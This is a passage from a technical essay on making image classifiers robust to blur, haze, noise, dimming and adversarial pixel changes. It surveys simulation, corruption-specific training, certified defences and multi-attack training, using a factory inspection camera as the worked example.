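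They also tested a leading defence for handwritten digits, which had survived many attempts to break it within its stated limit on pixel changes. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the defence failed on every image. Drawing a randomly placed line across the picture was nearly as effective, causing an error after a median of six attempts.

Carlini and colleagues defend narrow threat models as exercises because a network that fails under small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. Failing such a test is therefore informative, even if passing it isn't. This is a good reason to run the test, but it gives little reason to base a product's requirements on the range of changes the test covers.

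Of the four premises, this one gives the strongest support for specifying the range before training, at least for defences that enforce insensitivity. A developer can correct a badly worded claim after the model is finished, but if training has taught the model to ignore scratches, rewording the claim won't make the model sensitive to them again.

### Anticipating a shift or reacting to it

This argument assumes that the defender must be ready before the shift arrives. Gilmer and colleagues use an existing distinction between proactive defences, which must anticipate an attack, and reactive ones, which can adapt to attacks already under way. The distinction applies equally well to shifts that involve no attacker, such as a new lamp or an unusual winter.

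Reacting to attacks is appealing where attackers keep changing their methods, because a list of last year's attacks goes out of date. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter designed to counter a trick that was common at the time, misspelling the words that filters look for. The filter never stopped all spam, but it didn't need to, because it addressed a real attack. Where a defence has to anticipate attacks, a description of what attackers can change will usually last longer than a list of the attacks they have used so far.

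Reacting also avoids the impossibility results, which assume that the learner never sees a labelled example from the new conditions. Inspecting ten parts is enough to detect the label flip. A model that was right 97% of the time will get about 10 of them right if nothing has changed and about 0 if the labels have flipped. The chance of it getting 5 or more right after a flip is roughly five in a million. A smaller change takes more inspections to detect. If steam has cut accuracy from 97% to 90%, a check of 200 parts should find about 20 errors instead of 6.

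Once the engineers detect a change, they still have to find out what changed. Namkoong describes a method that splits a drop in performance by cause. It compares the model's errors on inputs that occur in both the old and the new data, which shows whether the relation between input and answer has changed. The rest of the drop comes from a different mix of inputs, or from inputs that the old data didn't contain. If familiar inputs have only become more or less common, re-weighting may be enough. New kinds of input call for new labelled examples, and a changed relation may require different measurements.

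A developer who plans to react to shifts as they appear can leave more out of the range, but has to specify how many inputs to check and how often, who supplies the correct answers, and what the system does in the meantime. This approach also requires that the first failure be tolerable. A mislabelled part can go back for inspection, but a car driving at speed into its first dense fog may have no chance to collect ten labelled examples.

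## Preparing a model for one known corruption

Engineers who know which corruption to expect can prepare the model before it fails. Suppose motion blur is the only corruption affecting the camera above the conveyor belt. The engineers can measure how strong the blur gets, simulate it and train the model on the simulated pictures. They may also be able to remove some of the blur before the picture reaches the model, or prove that a certain amount of blur can't change the model's answer.

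### Measuring and simulating the corruption

The severity can often be calculated from the physics. If the parts move at speed $v$, the shutter stays open for time $t$ and the picture has $r$ pixels per millimetre, each point smears over $k=v\,t\,r$ pixels. A belt speed of 600 mm/s, an exposure of 2 milliseconds and 5 pixels per millimetre give 6 pixels of blur, which is the limit in the belt camera's threat model. At 900 mm/s the blur is 9 pixels, so the threat model should probably state the top belt speed too.

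If nobody has logged the speed, the engineers can estimate the blur from stored pictures. *Estimation of motion blur kernel parameters using regression convolutional neural networks* (2023) describes a network with two outputs that estimate the length and angle of the blur, even in noisy pictures. A network that chose from a fixed set of options would need 13,034 outputs to cover the same lengths and angles.

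To simulate motion blur, the engineers replace each pixel with the average of $k$ pixels along the direction of movement. Haze has a simple formula too, which *DeepCert* (2021) gives as

$$x'=(1-\epsilon)\,x+\epsilon\,C$$

where $x$ is the original pixel, $C$ is the colour of the haze and $\epsilon$ is its density. At $\epsilon=0.5$, a scratch that was 40 grey levels darker than the metal is only 20 levels darker. The formula treats every pixel alike. That may be good enough for steam above a belt, but on a road, distant objects disappear into fog before near ones do.

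Some corruptions have side effects that a simulation should include. Dim light makes a picture grainier as well as darker, because the sensor collects less light. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) made a low-light version of a set of small photographs by lowering the brightness and adding this graininess (shot noise).

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial project on a network that detects wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. A new fire seen from far away is smaller than one pixel, so its appearance depends mainly on how the optics blur it, which varies slightly between units of the same sensor. The manufacturer supplied a function that describes how the fire's energy spreads over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and laboratory measurements confirmed that the function's error was negligible next to the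 sensor's noise. The team could then insert simulated fires with realistic blur into real flight recordings.

### Training on one corruption

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of how far the benefits of such training extend, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. They trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of nine versions of the pictures: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, two kinds of filtering (one of which blurs), scrambled phase, rotation and two kinds of noise. For distortions with several strengths, they trained on every strength used in the test.

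Human observers, usually five or six per distortion, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and clicked on a category. Each specialised network beat them by a large margin on its own distortion, though there were no human results for salt-and-pepper noise. The comparison favoured the networks, which had gone through the distorted training pictures 100 times, while people saw each picture only briefly. Still, the results are encouraging for a developer who knows the corruption, because a standard network and standard training were enough.

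Robustness to one distortion did not transfer to others, even similar ones. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. People find the two much alike, but networks trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on uniform noise plus one other distortion. These networks did better on both, and on a few distortions they had not seen. However, they trained for twice as long, and a network trained for longer on uniform noise alone also improved, so the extra distortion may have contributed little. Two more networks were each trained on every version of the pictures except one type of noise. They reached high accuracy on all eight versions they had seen, but only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, while a network specialised for that noise scored above 70%.

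These distortions were heavy. The uniform noise, for instance, was added to pictures that had already lost their colour and 70% of their contrast. The result shows that training a network on eight kinds of picture can fail to prepare it for a ninth, but the failure might have been less extreme with milder noise.

### Why the gain is narrow

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains part of this pattern by splitting pictures into wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes, such as shading across an object, and high frequencies are edges, fine texture and grain. Noise and many kinds of blur mostly affect the high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mostly affect the low ones.

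To place a corruption on this scale, Yin and colleagues subtract the clean picture from the corrupted one and measure how much of the difference is high-frequency. If $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the share is

$$\frac{\lVert H(c(x)-x)\rVert^2}{\lVert c(x)-x\rVert^2}$$

Noise ruins fine detail, so a network trained on noisy pictures depends more on the coarse patterns that fog changes. The table gives accuracy on small photographs in ten categories, averaged over five severities of each corruption. The last column is for a network that receives every picture through a filter that removes high frequencies.

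| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 74% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57% | 80% | 88% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 86% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 82% |
| Low contrast | 82% | 57% | 69% |

Noise training raised accuracy by 24 points under shot noise but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 under low contrast. It also slightly lowered accuracy under motion blur, so an engineer shouldn't assume that training on noise will prepare a model for the blur on the belt.

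A more direct test by Yin and colleagues supports the explanation. When they added noise only in a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. With high-frequency noise, the noise-trained network did far better.

The account doesn't predict everything, though. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on it. Accuracy on the benchmark's densest fog, which is itself simulated, fell from 74% to 46%. They guess that natural pictures carry so much of their information in the low frequencies that a network can't just learn to ignore those frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random low-frequency changes destroy the normal statistics of a picture. It is therefore safer to train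 on simulated fog than on noise with a matching frequency profile, which can lower accuracy.

Yin and colleagues also repeated the 2018 experiment of training on all corruptions but one, with much better results. A network trained on every corruption except impulse noise got 90% right under impulse noise, compared with 54% after ordinary training. But its training set still included shot noise and speckle noise, which are closely related to impulse noise. A network trained on every corruption except fog got 91% right under fog, barely above the 90% from ordinary training.

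### Noise training that helps more widely

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that noise training can transfer quite well to other corruptions if the developer tunes it. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images in each batch. Accuracy on the 12 ImageNet-C corruptions that are not noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

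The strength of the noise mattered a lot, and a standard deviation of about 0.5 worked best, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used far stronger noise. They also found that continuing from a trained network worked better than training from scratch, which is what Geirhos and colleagues had done.

I find this convincing as evidence that the 2018 failure was not inevitable, but it doesn't overturn the frequency account.

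The gains were largest where that account predicts them, such as frosted-glass blur (27% to 38%) and pixelation (45% to 55%). Fog fell from 46% to 44% and low contrast stayed at 39%, but a 2-point loss in fog is much easier to accept than the earlier 18-point loss. The average is slightly inflated because Rusak and colleagues chose the noise strength by its score on ImageNet-C itself.

Their results also show that the best training depends on whether the developer wants to claim robustness to noise or to other corruptions. Sampling the noise from the benchmark's five weaker strengths gave 67% under Gaussian noise, against 58% for the single strength of 0.5. On the corruptions other than noise, the single strength did better, with 47.1% against 45.2%. A developer whose camera produces noisy images should therefore train on the noise strengths that occur in those images, even if another setting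 transfers better to other corruptions.

Rusak and colleagues then trained a small second network to produce the noise that most confused the classifier, updating the two networks in turn. This raised accuracy on the other corruptions only slightly further, to 47.7%. Varying the frequencies may do more to avoid the trade-off. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) found that adding wave patterns of many frequencies to an already varied set of alterations made a network less sensitive to disturbances across the whole frequency spectrum.

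### How strong the corruption gets

Knowing the type of corruption isn't enough, because a model can handle one strength and fail at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits at ten evenly spaced levels, and trained many networks on only clean digits and the weakest level. They then picked the networks that did best at level 4. With ordinary training, the small networks picked this way got 78% right at level 4, 48% at level 5 and 27% at level 6. Larger ResNet-50 networks were more accurate, but also fell from 97% to 84% to 55% at the same levels.

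A plausible reason is that the networks used small local details of the pen strokes, which survive mild noise but vanish under stronger noise. A test at level 4 would not have revealed this. It could also have led a developer to choose the wrong network, since the networks that did best at mild levels often did worse than others at strong levels.

Training on the strongest expected level doesn't always protect against milder ones. It did for noise on digits, but for rotated digits, training on clean pictures and the largest rotation could lower accuracy on the smallest rotations. For low-light photographs, adding pictures from the middle of the scale protected accuracy at milder levels, but adding only the darkest ones hurt accuracy at mild levels and on clean pictures. For the belt, this suggests training on blurs spread over the whole range from 0 to 6 pixels, and testing a little beyond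 it to see whether accuracy drops sharply there.

Digits are a simple test case, and accuracy does not always drop sharply when a corruption exceeds the range a model was prepared for. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, prepared an ImageNet model for brightness changes of up to 40%, and its accuracy fell by less than half a point when the change reached 50%.

### Removing the corruption first

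The filter in the last column of the table above is a simple way to deal with blur before the picture reaches the network. It discards fine detail from every picture, sharp or blurred, so that the network never learns to depend on detail that blur would destroy. Of the three methods, it gave the best results under both kinds of blur, but it lost 4 points on clean pictures and 8 in fog. It would also be a poor choice for finding scratches 2 pixels wide.

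The alternative is to restore the detail. If the engineers know the length and direction of the blur, software can partly reverse the averaging, but some information is lost permanently. A pattern that repeats every 6 pixels averages out to plain grey under a 6-pixel blur, and patterns close to that spacing become so faint that boosting them also boosts the camera's noise. The engineers then need to test the model on restored pictures, which have faults of their own. On a factory line, a brighter lamp and a shorter exposure may be simpler.

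### Proving that one corruption can't change the answer

A certified claim needs a proof, or certificate. Li, Rimanic and colleagues found a way to get one for Gaussian blur, which spreads each point into a soft round spot. If blur is measured by the square of its radius, blurring a picture by $\alpha$ and then by $\beta$ gives exactly the same result as blurring it once by $\alpha+\beta$.

Their classifier makes many copies of the incoming picture, blurs each copy by a random extra amount and takes the most common answer. If the picture already had blur $\alpha$, every copy just has $\alpha$ more than it would have had. The unknown blur therefore only shifts the distribution of a random number, and it is possible to calculate how far such a shift could change the vote. If the extra blur follows an exponential distribution with mean $m$, and a share $p$ of the copies of the sharp picture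 give the winning answer, that answer can't change as long as

$$\alpha< m\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

Choosing $m$ means choosing the severity range. For $\alpha=36$, which is a blur with a radius of 6 pixels, the table shows what each value of $m$ requires and the accuracy that Li, Rimanic and colleagues measured on 500 ImageNet pictures.

| Mean extra blur $m$ | Share of votes needed | Correct and certified | Correct on clean pictures |
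|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 48.4% | 53.2% |

An ordinary network got 74.4% of the clean pictures right but only about 8% when an attacker chose the blur within this range. The certified network's clean accuracy is about 15 points lower at $m=10$, which is a large loss for a factory that rarely sees blur.

The 51.6% is the share of test pictures for which the answer is proven to be right and to stay right under every Gaussian blur up to the limit. (Each proof has a small chance of error, set at 0.1%, because $p$ comes from a random sample of copies.) For new pictures, the figure is only an estimate. The proof doesn't cover motion blur, because it needs two blurs in a row to give a larger blur of the same shape, and averaging along a line twice doesn't do that. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the approach to defocus, zoom and rotational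 blur, with lower certified accuracy than for simpler changes. Combinations are harder still. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies blur and changes in position, brightness and contrast together, but only for 20% of pictures.

Refaeli and colleagues used a different kind of proof for the wildfire detector. They trained a small network to imitate the manufacturer's blur function, attached it to the front of the detector, and gave the combined network to a program that searches for counterexamples. For each background picture, the program had to either prove that the detector would report a fire for every position within the pixel, every plausible blur and every intensity in the required range, or find a case where it would not.

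It proved this for 548 backgrounds, found a counterexample for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251, with a limit of four hours per background. (These add up to 2,011, but the description of the set-up gives a total of 1,698.) Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average, and proofs took more than two hours. So even with one well-measured blur and a detector of only about 92,000 parameters, the team could guarantee this for only 27% of the backgrounds. The counterexamples also showed the engineers which backgrounds to add to the training data.

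### What newer models change

Developers now usually start from a network already trained on a huge and varied set of images. Li, Hong and colleagues used CLIP to test whether this helps. They kept its internal features fixed and trained only a final layer on clean digits. On clean digits, CLIP matched networks trained from scratch, but at the weakest level of noise its ResNet-50 version was more than 40 points behind them.

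Under rotation, by contrast, the pre-trained models were slightly worse than the others at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones. Li, Hong and colleagues suspect that rotated objects are common in the pre-training pictures and Gaussian noise is rare. Including some slightly noisy digits when training the final layer sometimes greatly improved robustness, including to stronger noise.

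These figures may understate what a developer could achieve today, because CLIP dates from 2021 and training only a final layer is a weak form of adaptation. But the CLIP-based classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 still failed under strong Gaussian noise. Researchers also ran new tests of models against people in 2025, updating the 2018 comparison.

The 2018 finding that has held up best is that a network can learn to perform very well on a corruption it trains on. The near-total failure on similar noise now seems at least partly due to heavy distortions and training from scratch. An engineer with a modern pre-trained model should first test it on simulated blur from 0 to 6 pixels, since it may already be good enough. If it isn't, training it on a few thousand blurred pictures of the right kind is probably a better use of resources than switching to a larger model.

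## Preparing a model for a list of known corruptions

The belt camera's threat model lists three corruptions: motion blur, dust on the lens and a dimming lamp. Simulating all three is not much harder than simulating one, but the engineers also have to decide how much each should count in training and whether one network should handle all three.

### Training for the average or for the worst member

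For each training picture $x$ with correct answer $y$, the engineers can make one altered copy per corruption. If corruption $c$ has weight $w_c$, average training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{c} w_c\,L\big(f_\theta(c(x)),y\big)\Big]$$

Worst-member training keeps only the highest loss for each picture, so it minimises the worst-case loss $L_{\text{worst}}$ defined earlier.

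In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) call average training the "avg" strategy and worst-member training the "max" strategy. Suppose the blurred copy of a part's image has a loss of 0.2, the dusty copy 0.5 and the dim copy 1.4. Average training with equal weights uses all three copies to update the model. Worst-member training uses only the dim copy until another copy has a higher loss.

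The average error across the list is the right measure to reduce when individual errors are tolerable and the engineers know how often each corruption occurs. If every misjudged part costs the factory the same amount, the expected cost is proportional to the error rate weighted by those frequencies. The error on the worst corruption matters more when a single failure could be disastrous, or when nobody knows the frequencies. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for resistance to many kinds of attack, likewise uses the expected error if the defender knows how often each attack occurs, and offers the largest error as an alternative.

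For natural corruptions, taking the maximum for each picture is often stricter than necessary. An attacker can try every change on the same picture, but a part usually passes under the camera once, under one set of conditions. A minimum accuracy for each corruption, as in the belt camera's threat model, is closer to what the factory needs. Dai and colleagues also allow a separate error limit for each attack. During training, engineers can work towards these minimums by giving more weight to any corruption on which the model's accuracy is too low.

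Worst-member training is also more sensitive than average training to a badly chosen list. If the list includes 40-pixel blur, which hides scratches completely, the blurred copies of scratched parts will usually have the highest loss, so training will concentrate on pictures that nobody could classify. Average training gives those pictures little weight if such blur is rare.

### One general model or several specialists

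A developer can train a specialist network for each corruption, with a selector to choose among them, instead of one network for the whole list. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) compared the two designs on handwritten digits with 15 corruptions, including fog, motion blur, stripes and shifts of position.

One defence puts a second network in front of a classifier trained on clean digits, to clean up corrupted ones. The second network has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and two decoders that rebuild pictures from the code. One decoder learns to rebuild clean digits and the other learns to rebuild corrupted ones. To clean a corrupted digit, the network encodes it and rebuilds it with the clean decoder. The corrupted training pictures need no labels or matching clean versions.

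The separate design used a different cleaning network for each corruption, while the joint design used one network for all 15. The table shows the classifier's mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions and the clean digits, which was 86.3% without cleaning.

| Corrupted training pictures per corruption | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 1,024 | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| 30,000 | 92.8% | 92.1% |

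With plenty of data, the specialists were 0.7 points ahead of the joint network. Their largest leads were on fog (98.9% against 95.3%), shifted digits (56.3% against 53.1%) and motion blur (96.0% against 93.2%). With 1,024 pictures per corruption, the joint network was slightly better, perhaps because it could learn from all 15 sets.

The comparison favours the specialists because Tibo and colleagues always used the right one, whereas a real selector makes mistakes. If the wrong specialist left accuracy at 86.3%, the same as with no cleaning, the selector would have to be right 89% of the time to match the joint network. If the wrong specialist cut accuracy to 60%, that requirement would rise to 98%.

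Neither design did much for shifted digits, which the classifier got right 52.6% of the time without any cleaning, so the system isn't robust to every corruption on the list, despite the mean of 92%.

Specialists make the most sense when something other than the picture identifies the corruption. The factory can measure the belt's speed and the lamp's output, so its selector wouldn't have to infer the corruption from the picture. Specialists also keep corruptions from interfering with each other during training. *M2Restore* (2025), which describes a network for restoring damaged pictures, warns that simply pooling several kinds of damage can make the results worse. *UniRestorer* (2024) avoids this by training the specialists first, freezing them and then training the selector.

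A recent contest suggests that one network can still handle several corruptions well. *The Second LoViF 2026 Challenge on Real-World All-in-One Image Restoration* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 20 teams that restored real pictures affected by blur, low light, haze, rain or snow. The score combined pixel accuracy with two measures of visual similarity. The top three teams each used a single model for all five conditions and scored 42.28, 41.81 and 41.40. The winning network had only 1.6 million parameters. The fourth team scored 34.81 with a system that identified the type of damage and sent the picture to a specialist model. The teams used different training data and network designs, so the selector may not explain the gap. The contest also did not test whether a classifier could recognise what was in the restored pictures.

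### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Sometimes no single model can cope with both of two changes, however it is trained. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for a simple task with two equally common answers, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature $x_0$, which equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

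An attacker can either move every feature by up to $2\eta$ or make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2 across all the features. The second limit is just enough to turn a strong feature of $+1$ into $-1$. By the theorem, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing.

With $d=100$, $\eta=0.3$ and $p_0=0.95$, a classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature is wrong on 5% of unchanged inputs. Moving every feature by 0.6 can reduce a strong feature of 1 to 0.4 but can't change its sign, so the error stays at 5%. The concentrated change flips the sign whenever the answer was right, so the error rises to 100%.

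Another classifier adds up the weak features. When the answer is $+1$, the sum has mean $100\times0.3=30$ and standard deviation 10, so it has the wrong sign about 0.1% of the time. Moving every feature by 0.6 in the wrong direction shifts the mean to $-30$ and raises the error to 99.9%. A concentrated change can lower the mean only to 28, which gives an error of 0.3%.

| Classifier | Small change to every feature | One concentrated change | Average error |
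|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.3% | 50.1% |

Combining the two more cleverly can't get the average below 50%. Suppose the attacker takes an input with answer $+1$ and lowers every weak feature by 0.6. Its weak features now look exactly like those of a $-1$, while its strong feature still points to $+1$. If the attacker instead takes an input with answer $-1$ and flips its strong feature, the result also has a strong feature that points to $+1$ and weak features that point to $-1$.

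The two groups of altered inputs have the same distribution. If a classifier outputs $+1$ on a share $p$ of them, it gets $p$ of the first group right and $1-p$ of the second. The same reasoning applies with the signs reversed, so the classifier's accuracies under these two changes add up to 1. A stronger attack can only lower these accuracies. As with the label flip, the learner can't distinguish between the two possible cases.

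A selector can't solve this either, because nothing in the input shows which change the attacker made. If outside information identified the change, two specialists would reduce the average error to about 2.6%.

Whether one classifier can withstand both types of change depends on the size of the changes. If the change to every feature were limited to 0.1 instead of 0.6, the sum of weak features would still have a mean of 20 under attack, and its error would be 2.3%. The same classifier has an error of 0.3% under the concentrated change, so it would handle both.

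Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for small changes to every feature combined with rotations and shifts. They warn that their artificial data are much simpler than real data, so the theorem doesn't show that a conflict must exist for photographs.

### Training against several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on small photographs in ten categories to see whether the same conflict occurs with real images. One attack could change every pixel slightly, while the other could concentrate its changes on a few pixels, within a limit on the total change. The table shows accuracy under attack. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under both attacks.

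| Attacks used in training | Every pixel | Concentrated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Concentrated only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average training | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst-member training | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The jointly trained networks resisted the attacks better overall than either specialist, but across the experiments their error on each attack was usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of the specialist trained for it. They still classified every training picture correctly under attack, so the difficulty was in generalising to new pictures. More training data might narrow the gap.

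Results on handwritten digits were much worse. Three networks, each trained against a different kind of pixel change, each resisted its own kind on 91%, 79% and 72% of pictures, but the best network trained against all three kinds resisted them all on only 52%. Part of the problem was that training searched for damaging changes by following the slope of the loss. The jointly trained networks learned to ignore faint pixels, which made the loss flat around many pictures, so the search missed weaknesses that other attacks could still find.

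Average and worst-member training both run a separate search for each type of attack. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, instead build up a single change to each image step by step, trying a move of every type at each step and keeping whichever raises the loss most. Models trained this way resisted all three types of attack on 58.4% of digits, compared with 42.1% for worst-member training and 34.9% for average training. On the small photographs, the figures were 47.0% for this method, 34.9% for worst-member training and 40.6% for average training.

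The two simpler methods ranked differently on the two datasets, so a developer can't assume that training for the worst member will give the best worst-case result. Both methods were also hard to tune. On digits, worst-member training passed 40% in only a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while the new method passed 50% in about 40% of its runs.

These results suggest that some of the apparent conflict came from poor training. On the photographs, the joint network resisted changes limited by straight-line distance 64.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a network trained only on those changes. It resisted concentrated changes 53.0% of the time, compared with 7.9% for a network trained only on them. Both gains would be hard to explain if the two kinds of robustness excluded each other.

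Longer lists of attacks are still very difficult to defend against. MultiRobustBench tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. It scores a model on each attack by dividing the model's accuracy by that of a network trained on that attack, then multiplying by 100. The best average score was 67.76. On its worst attack, every model did worse than random guessing, and the highest score was 3.30. Training for longer raised the average score but lowered the worst-attack score, and extra training data improved only the average.

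However, none of the 16 models had trained on all nine types. The 3.30 therefore mostly reflects what happens when attacks go beyond the training list, and is weaker evidence of how well a model can learn a list it trains on in full.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) is the study with the longest training list, at 21 attacks. These include artificial snow, fog, blur and JPEG compression, and an attacker chooses the details to cause errors. The researchers started with a network that already resisted small changes to every pixel. They trained it further on one attack after another, with three passes through the data for each, and recorded how each round changed its resistance to the other attacks.

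Training against norm-limited pixel changes improved resistance to most of the weather-like and other visible changes, but training on most of these visible changes reduced resistance to the pixel changes. Overall, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

Mixing the attacks during training worked much better than taking them in turn. On the small photographs, the network's weighted average accuracy under attack rose from 33.5% to between 51% and 52%, depending on the method of mixing. Choosing one attack at random for each training step gave 51.4%, while using all 21 at every step gave 51.5% and took about 20 times as long. Wang, Wei and colleagues also found that adding more types of attack steadily improved the overall average but slightly reduced resistance to pixel changes. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks slightly reduced resistance to two other groups of attacks.

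### How much of this applies to weather and dust

Most of this evidence concerns attackers, and the worked example shows why that matters. The small change defeats the sum of weak features because the attacker pushes every feature away from the correct answer. If each feature instead moves by 0.6 up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel and the sum has the wrong sign only about 0.5% of the time. Flipping the strong feature doesn't affect the sum, so the same classifier now handles both the random change and the flip.

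Natural corruptions aren't always random in this way. A dimming lamp might lower every feature by 0.6. The sum would then indicate $-1$ for nearly every input, giving an error of 50%. But a model can learn to allow for the lamp because it affects both answers equally. A sum near 30 still means $+1$, and a sum near $-90$ means $-1$. Only sums near $-30$ are ambiguous, since they could come from a normally lit $-1$ or a dim $+1$, and there the strong feature gives the right answer 95% of the time. If the lamp is dim for half the inputs, the total error is about 2.6%.

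Real networks seem to do something similar. Tibo and colleagues' joint network was less than a point behind 15 specialist networks, and the 2018 networks trained on eight kinds of picture did well on all eight. A short list is also easier to train on than an attack, because engineers can generate every entry at several severities instead of relying on a search that may miss the most damaging change.

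The attack results give little reason to fear that adding fog to the training pictures will ruin a network's performance under blur, but they don't rule out smaller conflicts. Tramèr and Boneh note that earlier studies of natural corruptions also found no single classifier that was best under all of them. But those studies didn't train each classifier on the full list, so they don't show how much of the difference joint training could remove.

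Engineers can measure how much accuracy a general model loses on their own list with the ratio from MultiRobustBench. They train a specialist for each corruption and divide the general model's accuracy by the specialist's. Tibo and colleagues' joint network would score 96 in fog and 94 on shifted digits. The second score is high even though the joint network got only 53% of the shifted digits right, because the specialist was nearly as bad. Engineers therefore also need to check the model's accuracy against the required minimum.

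### Corruptions that occur together

A model can pass separate tests for two corruptions and fail when they occur together. Motion blur of 6 pixels reduces the contrast of the scratch on the steel part to about 13 grey levels. Dimming the lamp to 60% of its rated output, without blur, reduces it to 24 levels, and the two together reduce it to 8. If the network needs about 10 levels to distinguish a scratch from camera noise, it will find the scratch in both separate tests but miss it when the belt runs fast under an old lamp.

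Rain and blur can combine in the same way. Blur removes fine detail from a road sign, and raindrops cover some of the larger shapes that the model could still have used. A model that does well on rain and blur separately may still fail when they occur together, because the image may no longer contain enough information to identify the sign.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten characters, small photographs and faces. The training pictures were either clean or had one of six corruptions: low contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a quarter turn or a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. The order mattered, because blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise, while noise added after blurring stays sharp.

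Accuracy on the single corruptions was close to that of a network trained and tested on clean pictures. It was lower with two corruptions, though still far above chance, and rarely above chance with five or six. Some of the heavier combinations probably destroy most of the useful information, but that can't explain all the losses, because accuracy also fell for pairs of fully reversible changes, such as inverting the colours and turning the picture.

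Training the network to produce the same internal description of a picture under every corruption helped only slightly. A modular design, with a separate module to undo each corruption inside the network, usually did better. It applied the relevant modules one after another, but someone had to specify which corruptions were present, and the results varied a lot between training runs. Mason and colleagues present it as a way to study the problem, not as a finished method.

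Tramèr and Boneh tested milder mixtures, in which the attacker split a fixed budget between two kinds of change, such as 40% of the allowed rotation and 60% of the allowed pixel noise. The networks had already been trained on both kinds separately.

| Data and types of change | Accuracy when the attacker picks one type | Accuracy when the attacker can mix them |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixel noise and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% |
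| Photographs, pixel noise and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Photographs, two kinds of pixel noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

A model that adds up weighted pixel values shows why the loss in the last row is small. Suppose the two kinds of noise at full strength can lower its score by $a$ and $b$. A mixture with a share $\beta$ of the first lowers the score by at most $\beta a+(1-\beta)b$, which is never more than the larger of $a$ and $b$. Networks behave roughly like this for small changes in pixel values. The same reasoning doesn't apply when rotation is combined with noise, because rotation moves the features to different pixels and the noise then acts on a different picture.

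The most direct remedy is to include combinations of corruptions in the training pictures, but as M2Restore notes, there are too many to cover them all. *Robust Weight Signatures* (2023) describes a less demanding method. It records how a network's weights change when it is trained to resist one corruption, then adds the recorded changes for several corruptions to a single network. Engineers can adjust the size of each change to make the network more robust to a particular corruption without further training. They would still have to test the resulting network on the combinations.

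Engineers should start with corruptions that share a cause or affect each other. Rain often comes with haze, for example. If a factory camera compensates for a lamp at 60% output by keeping its shutter open 1.67 times as long, 6 pixels of motion blur from the moving belt become 10. The lamp and the belt speed are each within their stated limits, but the blur is now outside its range. To catch this, the engineers have to simulate the lamp, shutter and belt together instead of applying a dimming filter and then a blur filter.

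## Training for corruptions nobody has named

No threat model for the belt camera will list everything that can happen to it. A hose might leak a film of oil onto the lens, or a replacement lamp might flicker. The engineers can't simulate a problem they haven't thought of, but they can train the network on a wide variety of other alterations and hope what it learns also helps with the unforeseen ones.

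No method can prepare a model for every possible change, as the label flip showed, and general methods aren't meant to. They assume that the picture still contains the information the model needs, and that the new corruption has something in common with the training data. A film of oil that softens a scratch may meet both conditions, but one that hides the scratch fails the first. A developer who uses a general method has therefore still chosen a range of corruptions, through the choice of alterations or data, but can't say exactly where that range ends.

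### Mixing simple alterations

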